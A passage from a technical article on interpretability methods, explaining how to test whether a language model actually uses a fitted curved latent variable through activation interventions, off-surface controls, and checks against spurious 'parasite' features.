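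Harrasse and colleagues tested whether their regimes satisfy the Markov condition, under which the next regime depends only on the current one. They squared the matrix of switching probabilities and compared it with the switches they counted over two steps. Reasoning models usually had a smaller relative discrepancy than shuffled sequences did. This is weak evidence, because shuffled sequences also satisfy the condition. Each regime in a shuffled sequence is independent of the one before, so apart from sampling error both matrices contain only the overall frequencies of the regimes. The smaller discrepancy in the real sequences may therefore mean only that they had less sampling error relative to the size of the matrix entries. Harrasse and colleagues also compared models in which the next regime depended on one or two previous regimes, and the comparison favoured one previous regime in most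 of the reasoning-model runs. This is more direct evidence, though it concerns the regime labels and not the activations.

### Moving the activation along the surface

A fit can pass all seven checks and still describe something that the network computes but never uses. In an artificial network, an experimenter can test whether the network uses it by changing the activation and running the later layers. This is seldom possible in brains, because nobody can set thousands of neurons to chosen values at once.

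Suppose the fitted model assigns the activation x a latent state z, and the experimenter wants to move it to z′. The edited activation is

x′ = x + f(z′) − f(z)

which keeps everything the latent model failed to explain. The experimenter moves z′ along the recovered curve in small steps and records the output each time, for example the probability of each possible answer. If the network uses the variable, the output should follow it. For a character count, moving from 40 to 80 should make the network behave at the halfway point as if it had counted 60.

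Two comparisons help interpret the result. The first replaces the curved path with a straight line between the same two activations, so the paths differ only in the states between them. If the output changes in the same way along both, the network doesn't use the curvature. The second moves the activation off the surface by the same amount. If that changes the output just as much and in the same direction, the surface has no special effect on the output.

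The choice of endpoints affects how well the test distinguishes the straight line from the arc. On a ring, the midpoints of the two paths have the same angle and differ only in their distance from the centre. With seven evenly spaced weekdays, the straight line from Monday to Wednesday passes Tuesday's angle at 62% of the ring's radius, and a network that responds mainly to angle would respond almost identically to both midpoints. From Monday to Thursday, the line's midpoint is at 22% of the radius, which makes for a much sharper test.

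A move off the surface can be much more extreme than a move of the same length along it. If activations have a standard deviation of 1 along the curve and 0.1 across it, a move of length 1 is one standard deviation along the curve but ten across it. The ten-deviation move may damage the output only because the later layers have never received activations like that. Comparing moves matched in standard deviations, as well as moves matched in length, separates this damage from a real effect.

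The earlier interventions on the weekday circle and the character count do not settle whether language models use curves. Together, the weekday results suggest that the network uses the day and ignores the positions between days. For the character count, the experimenters replaced a whole flat space, so their test cannot separate the effect of the curve from that of the space around it.

#### When a successful intervention misleads

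Even an intervention that works as predicted can be spurious. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and another that steers the output.

Suppose a direction d is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, and nothing later in the network uses it to choose a verb. Another direction s controls the verb, which is singular when s is negative and plural when it is positive. All the sentences have singular subjects, so s is −1 throughout. Now describe the activation by two new coordinates,

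u = d and w = s − 2d

and replace the u of a masculine sentence with the u of a feminine one while holding w fixed. The value of d rises by 2, so s has to rise by 4 to keep w the same. It goes from −1 to 3, and the verb becomes plural. The experiment seems to show that gender controls the number of the verb, but the coordinates created the connection.

Sutter and colleagues produced this effect in Pythia-1B, a small open language model. They also found it in Llama 3.1 8B for the carried digit in two-digit addition, a case that a benchmark had treated as plausible. In both models, the map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

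They then swept an activation across the whole recovered plane and recorded the output at each point. For the spurious features, the real prompts all lay in a region where the output stayed the same, and the output changed only in areas that no real prompt reached. For true subject-verb agreement, the singular and plural prompts lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. The same sweep would also work on a curved surface. Each real activation should lie where the edited network gives the same answer as the unedited network.

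For their other check, Sutter and colleagues removed the plane. Llama's accuracy on addition went from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average. Either the network didn't need the supposed carry variable to add, or other parts made up for its loss, which they acknowledge is possible. The equivalent check for a latent dynamical model is to replace f(z) with its average and measure how much worse the network performs.

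*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) shows formally that even when a network and a simpler model agree under every corresponding intervention, that agreement may not show where in the network each variable is located. For a fitted surface, evidence of location has to come from repeating the sweep, the removal test and the comparison with moves off the surface at several layers.
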